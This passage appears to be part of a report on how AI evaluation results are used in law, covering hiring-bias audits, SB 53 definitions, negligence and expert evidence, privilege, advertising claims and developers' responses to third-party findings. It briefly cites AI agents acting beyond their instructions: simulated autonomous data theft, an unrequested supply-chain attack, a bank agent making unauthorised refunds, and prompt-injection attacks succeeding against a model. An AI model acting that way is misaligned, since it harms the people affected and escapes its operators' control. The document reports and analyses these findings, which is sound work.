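American employment law has used numerical tests for much longer. In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which include the four-fifths rule. Officials compare the rates at which an employer selects applicants from each racial, ethnic or sex group. If one group's rate is less than four-fifths of the highest rate, the agencies generally regard the difference as evidence of adverse impact.

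The ratio does not account for how many people applied. The last column below gives the probability of a gap at least as large, in either direction, if the employer were equally likely to select a person from either group. The calculation uses Fisher's exact test for the small samples.

| Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Ratio | Result under the rule | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
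| 12 of 20 (60%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 0.75 | Fails | About 53% |
| 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 0.83 | Passes | About 75% |
| 6,000 of 10,000 (60%) | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 0.83 | Passes | Practically zero |

In the first case, one more hire from group B would change the result from a fail to a pass. In the last case, the employer passes even though it selected a thousand fewer people from group B, a gap of about 14 standard errors. An official who looked only at the ratio would investigate the small employer but not the large one.

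The guidelines account for both problems. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. The four-fifths figure was a rule of thumb for deciding which cases to examine.

A court considers more than the difference in selection rates. Under disparate-impact law, an employer can defend a selection method by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an effective alternative that discriminates less. Passing or failing the four-fifths rule does not settle whether a test is lawful. A strength test for firefighters, for example, may fail the rule and still be lawful. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact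 cases low priority, but his order did not change the statute under which applicants can sue.

Engineers nevertheless adopted the ratio as though it were the legal test. In *The Four-Fifths Rule Is Not Disparate Impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) trace how researchers turned one part of the law into a "disparate impact" metric and built it into popular fairness software. They call this "epistemic trespassing", which is when experts in one field make claims in another without the necessary knowledge. The software only divides one percentage by another, but a developer who sees a result of 0.83 may believe it has found the model lawful.

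The criticism is fair when a tool labels its output "disparate impact" and gives 0.8 as the limit. An engineer can still use the ratio to find differences worth investigating, provided that somebody also checks the sample size, whether the model predicts job performance, and whether a less discriminatory method is available.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, uses a similar ratio. An employer that uses an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions must have had an independent auditor test it within the past year, and must publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" by dividing each group's selection rate by that of the group the tool selects most often. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the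 median.

The city set no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and still comply, although the figure might help a rejected applicant who sues under other laws. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, and it does not have to check whether the tool picks people who can do the job. Employers can also share an audit based on pooled data, so an average of 0.9 could hide one employer with a much lower ratio.

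For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. Nobody could tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it applies and do not have to publish their reasons for deciding that it does not. New York City's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or can overrule a human conclusion.

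Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and found that the law had not created an effective auditing system. It left auditors, software suppliers and employers to settle basic questions, including which tools the law covered and who counted as an independent auditor. Auditors also struggled to get the data they needed.

New York State's comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city had received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in two years. Candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool if nobody has told them an employer used it.

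The incentives help explain the low numbers. Penalties start at no more than $500 and rise to at most $1,500 per violation, which may cost an employer less than publishing a poor ratio would. Frontier AI laws have larger penalties, and regulators can identify the covered companies more easily because they can check a developer's revenue and often estimate its computing power. This is an advantage of computing thresholds, despite what they leave out. Like the city's law, however, SB 53 does not require a good result.

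### Phrasing a finding for a legal term

An evaluator can make a result useful to a lawyer by dividing the legal term into its parts and stating which parts the test addressed. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, through certain kinds of conduct in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. One kind of conduct is a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Tern's test addresses only part of this definition.

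| Part of the definition | What the evaluator can report | What remains to be decided |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack without meaningful human oversight | With safeguards off, Tern copied records from 30 of 50 simulated networks without human help. | Whether attackers could do this with the released version. |
| More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | The test did not measure financial losses. | How many practices attackers could reach, and which costs count. |
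| A single incident | The test treated the networks separately. | Whether thefts from many practices would form one incident. |
| Foreseeable and material risk | The result is evidence about ability in one simulation. | Whether the whole body of evidence meets the legal standard. |

If each theft cost a practice $50,000, attackers would need 20,000 successful thefts to cause $1 billion in losses. At Tern's 60% success rate, they would have to attack about 33,000 practices. These figures help show which further evidence matters most, but they are assumptions about crime, not test results. A lawyer would still have to decide whether the thefts counted as one incident and whether the cost of replacing stolen records counted as a loss of property.

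The evaluator should therefore write neither "Tern poses a catastrophic risk" nor "we found no catastrophic risk". A defensible sentence would be "With its safeguards off, Tern copied records from 30 of 50 simulated dental networks without human help, which is evidence that it can attack similar networks autonomously." The evaluator can then add that the test did not measure financial losses or the effect of the safeguards.

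Different laws require different comparisons. Under EU law, a "systemic risk" must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. For an EU regulator, the evaluator should also report how the leading models performed on the same fifty networks. For California, a comparison with people who have only the internet can matter more in a biological test, because SB 53 excludes harm from information already publicly available in substantially similar form.

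Some proposals would require evaluators to make a legal judgement. Under Anthropic's draft, they would have to tell the Commerce Department about an "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours of completing an assessment. Before testing, an evaluator and a lawyer could agree on which observations would bear on each listed risk and on whether it is imminent. The report could then list those observations separately from the evaluator's conclusion, so that officials or a judge who read "imminent" differently could still use the evidence.

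## Test results in liability, courts and claims to customers

People can sue an AI developer for harm its model caused even if the developer broke no AI statute. They would usually rely on tort law, which American judges have mostly built up case by case. The law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. A lawyer advising either a developer or a business that uses its models therefore needs to know how a judge and jury would treat an evaluation.

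### What the plaintiff has to prove

To prove negligence, the injured person, or plaintiff, must show a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and harm. According to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, a company has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage property. It owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who never bought its product. The duty is much narrower for purely financial or emotional harm.

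A company is liable only for harm it could have foreseen. The litigator Elizabeth Och (2026) explains in *Negligence & AI* that courts often consider whether a reasonable company would have anticipated the category of risk, even if nobody could have predicted the exact event. An evaluation can show that a category was foreseeable. After Tern, the hypothetical hacking model, copied patient records from 30 of 50 simulated dental practices, its developer could hardly argue that the theft of records from a real clinic was unforeseeable.

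Developers may reply that the thief, not the company, caused the harm. This defence usually fails if the misuse was foreseeable, and many developers have published warnings about such misuse. But van der Merwe and colleagues point out that some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society. States may also differ in how they treat AI developers.

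Breach depends on which precautions were reasonable. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula, under which a company is negligent if it omits a precaution when

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a $400,000 filter would prevent almost all thefts with Tern, which could cost dental practices $50 million. If the developer's staff thought the chance of such thefts was 0.1%, the expected loss would be $50,000, and the filter would seem unnecessary. If the test results raised their estimate to 2%, the expected loss would be $1 million, and leaving out the filter would look negligent.

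Tern's 60% success rate is only one factor in *P*, which also depends on how many thieves would use the model and how often they would get caught. Juries seldom do this arithmetic. California's standard instructions instead tell them to decide what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation.

### How one finding can help either side

Suppose thieves later use Tern against a real practice. If the developer saw the 60% result and released the model unchanged, the plaintiff can use the result to prove that the developer knew of the danger. A jury may then award punitive damages as well as compensation, because the developer consciously disregarded the risk. If the developer instead added filters, tested them and fixed the weaknesses it found, the same result, along with this later work, helps show that it took reasonable care. The developer might then win even though the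 thieves succeeded, since negligence law does not require perfect safety.

Claiming ignorance, even truthfully, would not help a developer much if it never tested Tern and a careful company would have. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a developer could plausibly be liable if it releases a model without carefully evaluating its potential for misuse or adding reasonable safeguards, and a criminal then uses it to cause damage.

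OpenAI has already used test results in its defence. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued the company in 2025, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged him. OpenAI responded that its GPT-4o model had passed thorough testing before release, including tests related to users' mental health, and cited its published safety scorecard. The complaint alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch the model before a Google product.

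These are the parties' claims, not a court's findings. To weigh the "pass", a jury would need to know which conversations OpenAI tested, what counted as passing and who set that standard. A test that used only single questions, for example, would be weak evidence of how a model behaves with a distressed person over several weeks.

In the cases Ramakrishnan found, AI developers defended themselves by arguing that they had taken reasonable precautions. None argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The quality of their testing is therefore likely to be a central issue if these cases reach trial.

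### Industry standards and a company's own promises

In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) surveyed American cases and found that following a recognised standard is almost never enough to prove that a company took reasonable care, though many developers would like it to be. Breaking a standard is also rarely enough by itself to lose the case. Their sample of reported cases is fairly small, and they used ChatGPT to help identify patterns and draft the article, so a lawyer should read the cases before relying on the details.

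A court can find a company negligent even if it followed common practice in its industry. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a court held that a tugboat's owner breached the duty of care by not equipping it with a working radio receiver, although tugboats commonly went without one. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, note that the court compared the cost of a receiver with the value of the lost cargo. An AI developer could lose on similar grounds if it skipped a cheap test that would have revealed a serious danger, even if every other company skipped it too.

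Courts also accept a company's internal policies as evidence. Suppose Tern's developer promises in its safety framework to make 300 attempts to bypass the filters, but its staff stop after 100. The plaintiff could argue that the company itself considered 300 attempts necessary. To establish that the promise created a separate legal duty, the plaintiff would usually have to show that somebody relied on it or that it increased the risk.

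Och warns that plaintiffs may present a company's vague statements about "best practices" as duties it set itself. She advises companies to adopt policies that are realistic, match the level of risk and describe what staff actually do. Having no policy would be worse, because the company would have little evidence of how it made its decisions.

The date of a standard affects what it can be used to prove. Hurwitz and Lu describe a case in which an engineering standard published in 1975 could not by itself show what the industry knew in 1974. In another case, the court let an expert use a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible. So the STREAM criteria for reporting biological tests, published in 2025, would be poor evidence of what developers knew in 2023, but they might still help show that a developer could have documented its tests better.

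Courts may exclude evidence of careful testing in some cases. Some states hold sellers strictly liable for certain product defects, so the plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness. Pennsylvania courts have excluded evidence of compliance with standards from such cases because it could distract the jury from the product. In 2025, a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, but the parties later settled. It is unclear whether other courts will also treat chatbots as products.

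### Whether better testing would have prevented the harm

The plaintiff must show both that a model caused an injury and that the injury would not have happened if the company had been careful. If the alleged breach is that the company didn't run a test, the plaintiff has to argue that the test would have revealed the fault and that the company would then have delayed the release or added a safeguard.

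An evaluator can help by running the missing test on the same version of the model. If the fault appears in 40 of 100 runs, even a short test before release would almost certainly have caught it. If it appears once in 10,000 runs, a test of 100 runs would have missed it about 99% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰). The company could then admit that it should have run the 100-run test and still argue that doing so would have made no difference. Both sides can use this evidence only if the company kept the old version and its settings, which is one reason Och recommends version control and audit trails.

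The legal scholar Gabriel Weil thinks the opacity of AI models will often defeat plaintiffs at this stage, and he favours strict liability instead. Ramakrishnan replies that courts already relax the requirement when proof is unusually difficult. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that a jury may infer causation when an act was negligent because it raised the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happened. A developer is therefore less likely to escape liability merely because nobody can explain its model's inner workings. But the victim still has to find out that a model was involved, and someone whose bank password was stolen may never learn this.

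### Proposals to change negligence law

Ramakrishnan proposes that courts adopt a "malfunction doctrine". If a model encouraged a user to kill himself, for example, the jury could infer from that alone that the developer had been careless. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it took reasonable care. Either version would help plaintiffs who cannot find an expert, since many people qualified to criticise a developer's tests used to work for developers or depend on them for access to models.

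The inference of carelessness is strongest when an ordinary test would have exposed the behaviour, and weaker when the failure is very rare. If a model fails once in ten million conversations, a hundred million conversations will produce about ten failures, and even extensive testing might not have found one beforehand. The milder version allows for this, because the jury may infer carelessness but does not have to.

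He also wants courts to widen the duty of care. If a careless developer's sales agent defrauds a customer, existing negligence law may provide no remedy when the loss is only financial. Under his proposal, developers would have to take reasonable care not to release agents that do what would be a serious wrong if a person did it.

Neither change would solve the problem of harms too large for a company to pay for. Ramakrishnan describes a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of damage. Choosing a $50 million advanced safety programme over a $10 million basic one would cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The extra $40 million would reduce society's expected loss by $1 billion (0.5% of $200 billion). But the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss would fall by just $25 million (0.5% of $5 billion), which is less than the upgrade costs.

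Under strict liability, a purely self-interested company would therefore choose the basic programme. Negligence gives it a better reason to upgrade, because a company that took reasonable care might owe nothing after a disaster. This incentive works only if the company expects a jury to recognise that the upgraded programme is better, so well-documented evaluations matter too. Ramakrishnan still considers tort law inadequate for the largest risks and wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' precautions before harm occurs.

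### Getting an evaluation before a jury

Jurors can rarely judge an AI evaluation without an expert's help. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in American federal courts. The party calling a qualified expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. The Supreme Court listed five factors for judging reliability in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which judges apply flexibly. State courts have their own rules, many of them similar.

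Suppose a software firm claims that GPT-6 Astra damaged its systems while working for one of OpenAI's customers. The firm's expert wants to rely on the AISI simulation in which Astra, with its cyber filters off, completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs.

| Daubert factor | How AISI's test fares |
|---|---|
| Can others test the method? | AISI repeated the runs and changed the instructions to see whether the attacks stopped. An opposing expert would need the simulation and the same unfiltered version of Astra to check the result. |
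| Peer review and publication | Publication lets other researchers criticise the test. Independent review of the transcripts and scoring would give a judge more reassurance. |
| Known or potential error rate | The estimated 95% interval, about 17% to 44%, covers only chance. Nobody has measured the error from treating the simulation as a guide to real use. |
| Standards that control the method | Evaluators have general guidance on good practice, but they still make many choices about the scenario, instructions and scoring themselves. |
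| General acceptance | Evaluators widely use simulations to look for misbehaviour. They disagree about how far the results apply elsewhere. |

A judge could reasonably admit an expert's opinion that unfiltered Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its instructions in a simulation. The judge should be much more sceptical if the expert testifies that "there is a 29.2% chance that Astra attacked this firm", because customers use Astra with filters and for other tasks, and OpenAI's own test produced a very different rate. Even if AISI ran its test perfectly, the judge would probably exclude this second opinion because the expert had not reliably applied the method to the facts.

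The result may be more useful to the firm as evidence that OpenAI had been warned. Whether the true rate is 20% or 40% matters less for that purpose. But the warning counts only from the date OpenAI learned of it. AISI published the result on 28 September 2026, more than three weeks after the release began, so publication alone could not show what OpenAI knew when it released the model.

Hurwitz and Lu found that disputes over technical standards often turn into disputes over experts. One court excluded an expert who had listed relevant standards but never applied them. Another let an expert use standards written for similar equipment because he explained why they fitted. An AI expert should likewise explain why a particular simulation resembles the events in the case, because citing a well-known evaluator will not be enough.

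### Standards of proof and 95% confidence

In most civil cases, including negligence cases, the plaintiff must show that a claim is more likely true than not, which lawyers often describe as a probability above 50%. Criminal prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard that courts generally refuse to express as a number. American courts also use an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence", for some matters, including punitive damages in many states.

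A 95% confidence level describes how often a statistical method gives misleading results by chance, whereas a standard of proof describes how strongly all the evidence must support a claim. A test at the 95% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is nothing to find. The share of its alarms that are correct depends on how common the thing being tested for is.

Suppose AI agents carried out 50 of 1,000 break-ins, and an investigator has a tool that looks for traces of such agents. The tool correctly flags 40 of the 50 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 950, or about 48. AI agents were therefore responsible for only 40 of about 88 flagged break-ins, or 45%. Even with an error rate of only 5% on break-ins that AI agents didn't carry out, a flag alone would not show that an AI agent was more likely than not responsible. A few other facts, such as an agent's login in the victim's records,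 could easily show this.

Evidence that falls short of statistical significance can also satisfy the civil standard. For example, the post hoc analysis of the laboratory trial with novices gave an 86% probability that AI helps at least a little with a typical task. If the only disputed question were whether AI helps novices on average, 86% would meet the standard, which requires more than 50%. A lawyer who dismissed the analysis as "not significant" would be applying the wrong standard.

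The same analysis is much weaker evidence about one person. If novices with AI are 1.42 times as likely to succeed, then of every 142 who succeed with AI, about 100 would have succeeded anyway. The other 42, or about 30%, succeeded because of AI. This assumes that AI did not cause anyone to fail who would otherwise have succeeded. Some courts have required a ratio above 2 when a plaintiff relies on group statistics alone, because the share of successes due to AI exceeds 50% only above that ratio. The trial's interval for the ratio runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true share could be zero or as high as 62%.

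### Testing under legal privilege

Because test results can become evidence against a company, its lawyers sometimes commission sensitive tests themselves, hoping to keep the results confidential under one of two rules. Attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, and it can extend to a technical consultant who helps the lawyer give that advice. The work-product rule covers documents that a party or its advisers prepare because they expect litigation. The other side can still obtain factual material from these documents if it has a substantial need for it and cannot reasonably get the equivalent elsewhere.

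Suppose a bank expects a lawsuit over its AI agent, and its lawyer hires a consultant to test the agent on 200 sample requests. During the test, the agent makes 12 refunds without permission. Attorney-client privilege would normally protect the lawyer's memo on whether the bank is liable, and the work-product rule would probably protect the consultant's report. Neither rule protects the facts about what the agent did to real customers. The plaintiff's lawyers can obtain the bank's ordinary transaction records, question its staff under oath and seek permission to have their own expert test the agent.

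Putting a lawyer in charge does not make a routine test privileged. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, although outside lawyers had overseen the work. The court concluded that the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. A developer whose safety framework requires it to test every model before release would probably face the same objection.

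Privilege also limits how a company can use a test. If the bank tells a jury that its agent passed, it will usually have to disclose related results it had kept confidential. If it restricts the report to a few lawyers and managers, the engineers who could fix the agent may never read it. It therefore makes sense to keep legal advice separate from an ordinary engineering record of what failed and what staff did about it.

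### Does liability discourage testing?

Ramakrishnan worries that liability gives companies a reason not to look for problems. Careful testing may help a company prove that it took reasonable care, but plaintiffs can use the test records to prove that it knew of a danger and to help link its product to an injury. In some other industries, regulators counteract this incentive by requiring tests and disclosure. EU and state laws on frontier AI now impose some requirements of this kind.

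The incentive can also affect how a company releases a model. When customers use a model through the developer's servers, the developer can log their requests. If the developer publishes the model's weights instead, victims of an attack will find it harder to show which model the attacker used. A company worried only about lawsuits might therefore prefer to publish the weights, even if that is more dangerous. Under negligence law, however, a jury could treat that choice as careless.

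Kierans and colleagues answer that good documentation can reduce liability for responsible developers. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough records of how a company manages risk can lower its legal exposure and make insurance easier to get. They also argue that strict documentation rules in aviation reduced uncertainty about liability without stifling innovation.

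The reply is convincing when a company can fix the fault it finds, but less so when, a week before a valuable release, it finds one it cannot fix. The company would then have to delay the model or release it with records showing it knew about the fault. Nuclear operators and aircraft makers work under regulators who demand records, so their experience does not show that AI companies would keep equally candid records voluntarily.

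Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators consider increasing liability for developers that fail to look for harms. A developer that loses a lawsuit could owe extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired competent independent evaluators. After certain catastrophes, directors and officers who had not hired such evaluators could be personally liable. Legislators could also penalize a developer that left out a safety measure a comparable company used, if the measure could plausibly have prevented the catastrophe.

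These penalties would reward companies for investigating, but only if somebody sued and won. They could also encourage companies to hire evaluators who were qualified on paper but unlikely to find much. Ramakrishnan himself doubts that any change to liability can fully remove the incentive to avoid bad news, which is one reason he wants investigation to be mandatory.

### Accuracy claims made to customers

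A company can also get into legal trouble by advertising its test results, even if nobody has been injured. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), Workado claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was more than 98% accurate across all types of text from generative AI programs. The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, alleged that independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general-purpose content.

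The difference probably had much to do with external validity. The FTC alleged that the underlying model could effectively classify only academic writing, but Workado sold the tool for ordinary web content. The complaint also alleged, as quoted by the consumer group Truth in Advertising, that Workado had not tested whether the tool would be as accurate on the marketing and other plain-language text its users typically submit.

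Truth in Advertising describes the 53% as the share of AI-written text that the tool identified, and calls it barely better than a coin toss. That comparison is fair if the figure is overall accuracy on an even mix of human and AI writing. If it is only the share of AI-written text identified, a buyer would also need to know how often the tool mislabels human writing as AI-written, because a detector that identifies 53% of AI text and never mislabels human writing could still be useful.

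The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. The order bars Workado from advertising the tool's accuracy unless it has competent and reliable evidence that the tool is as accurate as claimed. Workado must also keep that evidence, as State AG Report's *FTC Calls Out Workado's Misleading AI Detection Claims* explains. The order did not set a minimum accuracy, so a company in Workado's position could presumably still sell a detector that is 60% accurate if it advertised 60% and had tested the detector on the kind of text its customers check.

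In September 2024, Texas dealt with a stronger accuracy claim, made by Pieces Technologies. The company sold hospitals software that drafts clinical notes, and at least four major Texas hospitals used it. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2024) reported that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same limit.

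Neither number means much without a definition. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reported that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate is per summary, up to 54 of them could contain a severe error. If it is per statement, and each summary has 50 statements, there could be 2,700 severe errors. A hospital would also need to know who decided which errors were "severe". Even with a clear definition, Pieces would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen items and find no severe errors to support the claim with 95% confidence.

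The attorney general called the metrics "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that its rate was accurate. The settlement did not establish the true figure, but it requires Pieces to clearly disclose in its advertising what its metrics mean, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that Pieces can instead have a third party substantiate its claims. The agreement lasts five years, although Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the attorney general could rescind it after one year on request.

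A definition of "severe" would let a hospital see whether Pieces counted the errors the hospital's doctors care about. Pieces could still count those errors inaccurately, and evidence of the kind the FTC requires from Workado would address that problem. A hospital's lawyer could ask for both in the contract, along with a sample of checked notes from patients like the hospital's own.

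## What companies and governments did with published findings

The FTC could act against Workado because tests contradicted the accuracy the company had advertised. Most findings about frontier models give officials no such legal basis, so they lead to changes only if the developer or a government chooses to respond. Researchers have begun to count how often that happens.

### Counting the responses

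The largest count is in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), published by the Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, then narrowed the findings in stages.

| Stage | Findings | What qualified |
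|---|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 | A distinct finding about a frontier model |
| Adverse findings | 211 | Evidence, about an identifiable model or developer, of a possible safety hazard as developers' own frameworks describe one |
| Significant risks | 179 | The finding also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance |
| No adequate response on record | 154 | The company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response |

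To count, a company's response had to describe a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attribute it to the finding. Only 25 of the 179 findings (14%) had such a response. Suppose an evaluator publishes Tern's 30 break-ins and the developer adds a filter a month later. The filter counts if the developer credits the evaluation, but not if it announces only "improved cyber safeguards".

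Governments also responded to few of the findings. Casper and colleagues found documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one case involved binding action.

### What a missing record shows

Casper and colleagues conclude that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. It would be easy to shorten this to "companies ignore 86% of warnings", but the study does not establish that. What it measured is a product of two shares:

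share on record = share of findings acted on × share of those actions that the company documents and credits

A result of 14% could mean that companies acted on 28% of the findings and credited the evaluator half the time, or that they acted on 70% and gave credit one time in five. The public record is not enough to tell these cases apart.

Companies have some reasons to keep quiet about a repair. A public admission may help plaintiffs, and a detailed description may help attackers. The company may also have found the fault itself and see no reason to credit anyone else. But fixing a known hazard is usually good publicity, so silence is still weak evidence that the company made no repair.

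The study covers only published reports. If an evaluator privately warns a developer before release, the public may never learn about the warning or whether the developer repaired the model or ignored the problem. Because the study may miss both kinds of cases, it is hard to tell which way the omission biases the result.

The researchers defined hazards by the developers' frameworks, which makes the findings harder for companies to dismiss, but someone still had to judge whether each response was "proportionate". Casper has also co-written proposals for outside audits and deeper access, so he has a known position on the question. A second team could test the coding by classifying the same findings independently and checking how many of the 154 describe the same fault in the same model, since ten reports of one unrepaired weakness may reflect a single decision.

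The government figures partly reflect a lack of legal powers. California's SB 53, for example, took effect only in January 2026, nearly three years into the period. The newest findings also had less than three months to influence anyone before the study appeared.

If a bank finds no public response to a worrying result about its AI agent, it should write to the developer and ask what the developer changed and how it retested the model. The bank's lawyer should not allege that the developer did nothing.

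Public statements about risk have similar limits, because a company can manage a risk without mentioning it. *Unmitigated?* (2026) found that 32 of the world's 100 largest companies had not publicly acknowledged any AI risk, and estimated that the same was true of 62% of the largest 1,000 (95% interval 54% to 70%). Among the general-purpose AI developers it examined, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The study recommends asking companies which AI risks they face and how they mitigate each one. Omissions would be more informative if every company had to answer.

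### Who runs the tests and who pays for them

Developers produce most of the results that executives and officials see. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran and funded them. Developers ran 68% of these internally. About 166 were not run internally, an average of just over two per card. The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate.

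The outside evaluators get most of their funding from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and this funding is more concentrated than chance alone would explain. The funding map includes only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may miss some ties.

Concentrated funding affects how much weight an adviser should give to agreement between results, though it does not prove that the results are biased. If the same outside organisation used the same method for reassuring tests cited in two system cards, one mistake could have produced both results, but a reader may count them as two independent opinions.

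AI agents often have no published safety results. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, 25 of the 30 agents in one index had no disclosed internal safety results, and 23 had no data from third-party testing.

Even when an outsider has tested a model, readers may not know how much the developer shaped the report. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information rarely gives the precise test conditions or shows whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings. Developers usually grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluation organisations that might carry out the audits it recommends, though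 they also know these contracts better than most outsiders.

### How access creates dependence

An evaluator can depend on a developer for access even if it takes no money from the developer, as METR has acknowledged about itself. If developers can choose whom to invite next time, an evaluator may soften its wording without being asked.

Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "have all the bargaining power". The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) reported that evaluators without existing relationships with companies had limited access. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* says that leading companies' terms of service prohibit much independent safety research, so people who conduct it risk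 a ban or legal action.

Evaluators can also become dependent on a company through other business with it. In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator, although Accenture already had a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026), the legal scholar Aswad questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

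Such ties do not always suppress bad results. The testing company Gray Swan developed 12 safety tests with Nvidia, but its public tracker ranks an Nvidia model as the most vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads. These attacks succeeded against it 94.3% of the time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Gray Swan says it pays for these public assessments itself and controls their conclusions.

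Evaluators can also have reasons to exaggerate. Leicht argues that frightening findings about new abilities attract media and social media attention, which pushes organisations towards tests likely to produce them. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long warned of catastrophic risks from AI. The essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* makes the opposite accusation, that evaluators are too close to the companies and relieve them of the burden of proof. An adviser can check for both kinds of bias by asking whether the evaluator chose its tests and pass marks before seeing the results.

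### Who may change a report

When developers have the right to review reports before publication, the published evidence can be misleading even if every published report is accurate. Suppose evaluators find a serious fault in 40 of 100 assessments, and developers block half of those 40 reports. Of the 80 reports published, 20 would describe a serious fault, so the published rate would be 25% instead of 40%.

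Apollo Research disclosed the terms of its November 2026 agreement with OpenAI, and thezvi quotes them. A team of six will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports, which will include a list of questions the team could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

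The terms are stricter for what employees tell the team. Apollo can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or separate evidence, such as a log. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers of the final reports should therefore check for refusals and redactions before being reassured that no problem was reported.

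In *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo interviews and can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility. OpenAI also approves members of the assessors' teams in many cases, and it acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's publisher has sued OpenAI, but the restrictions the article describes come largely from the parties' announcements. Thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September.

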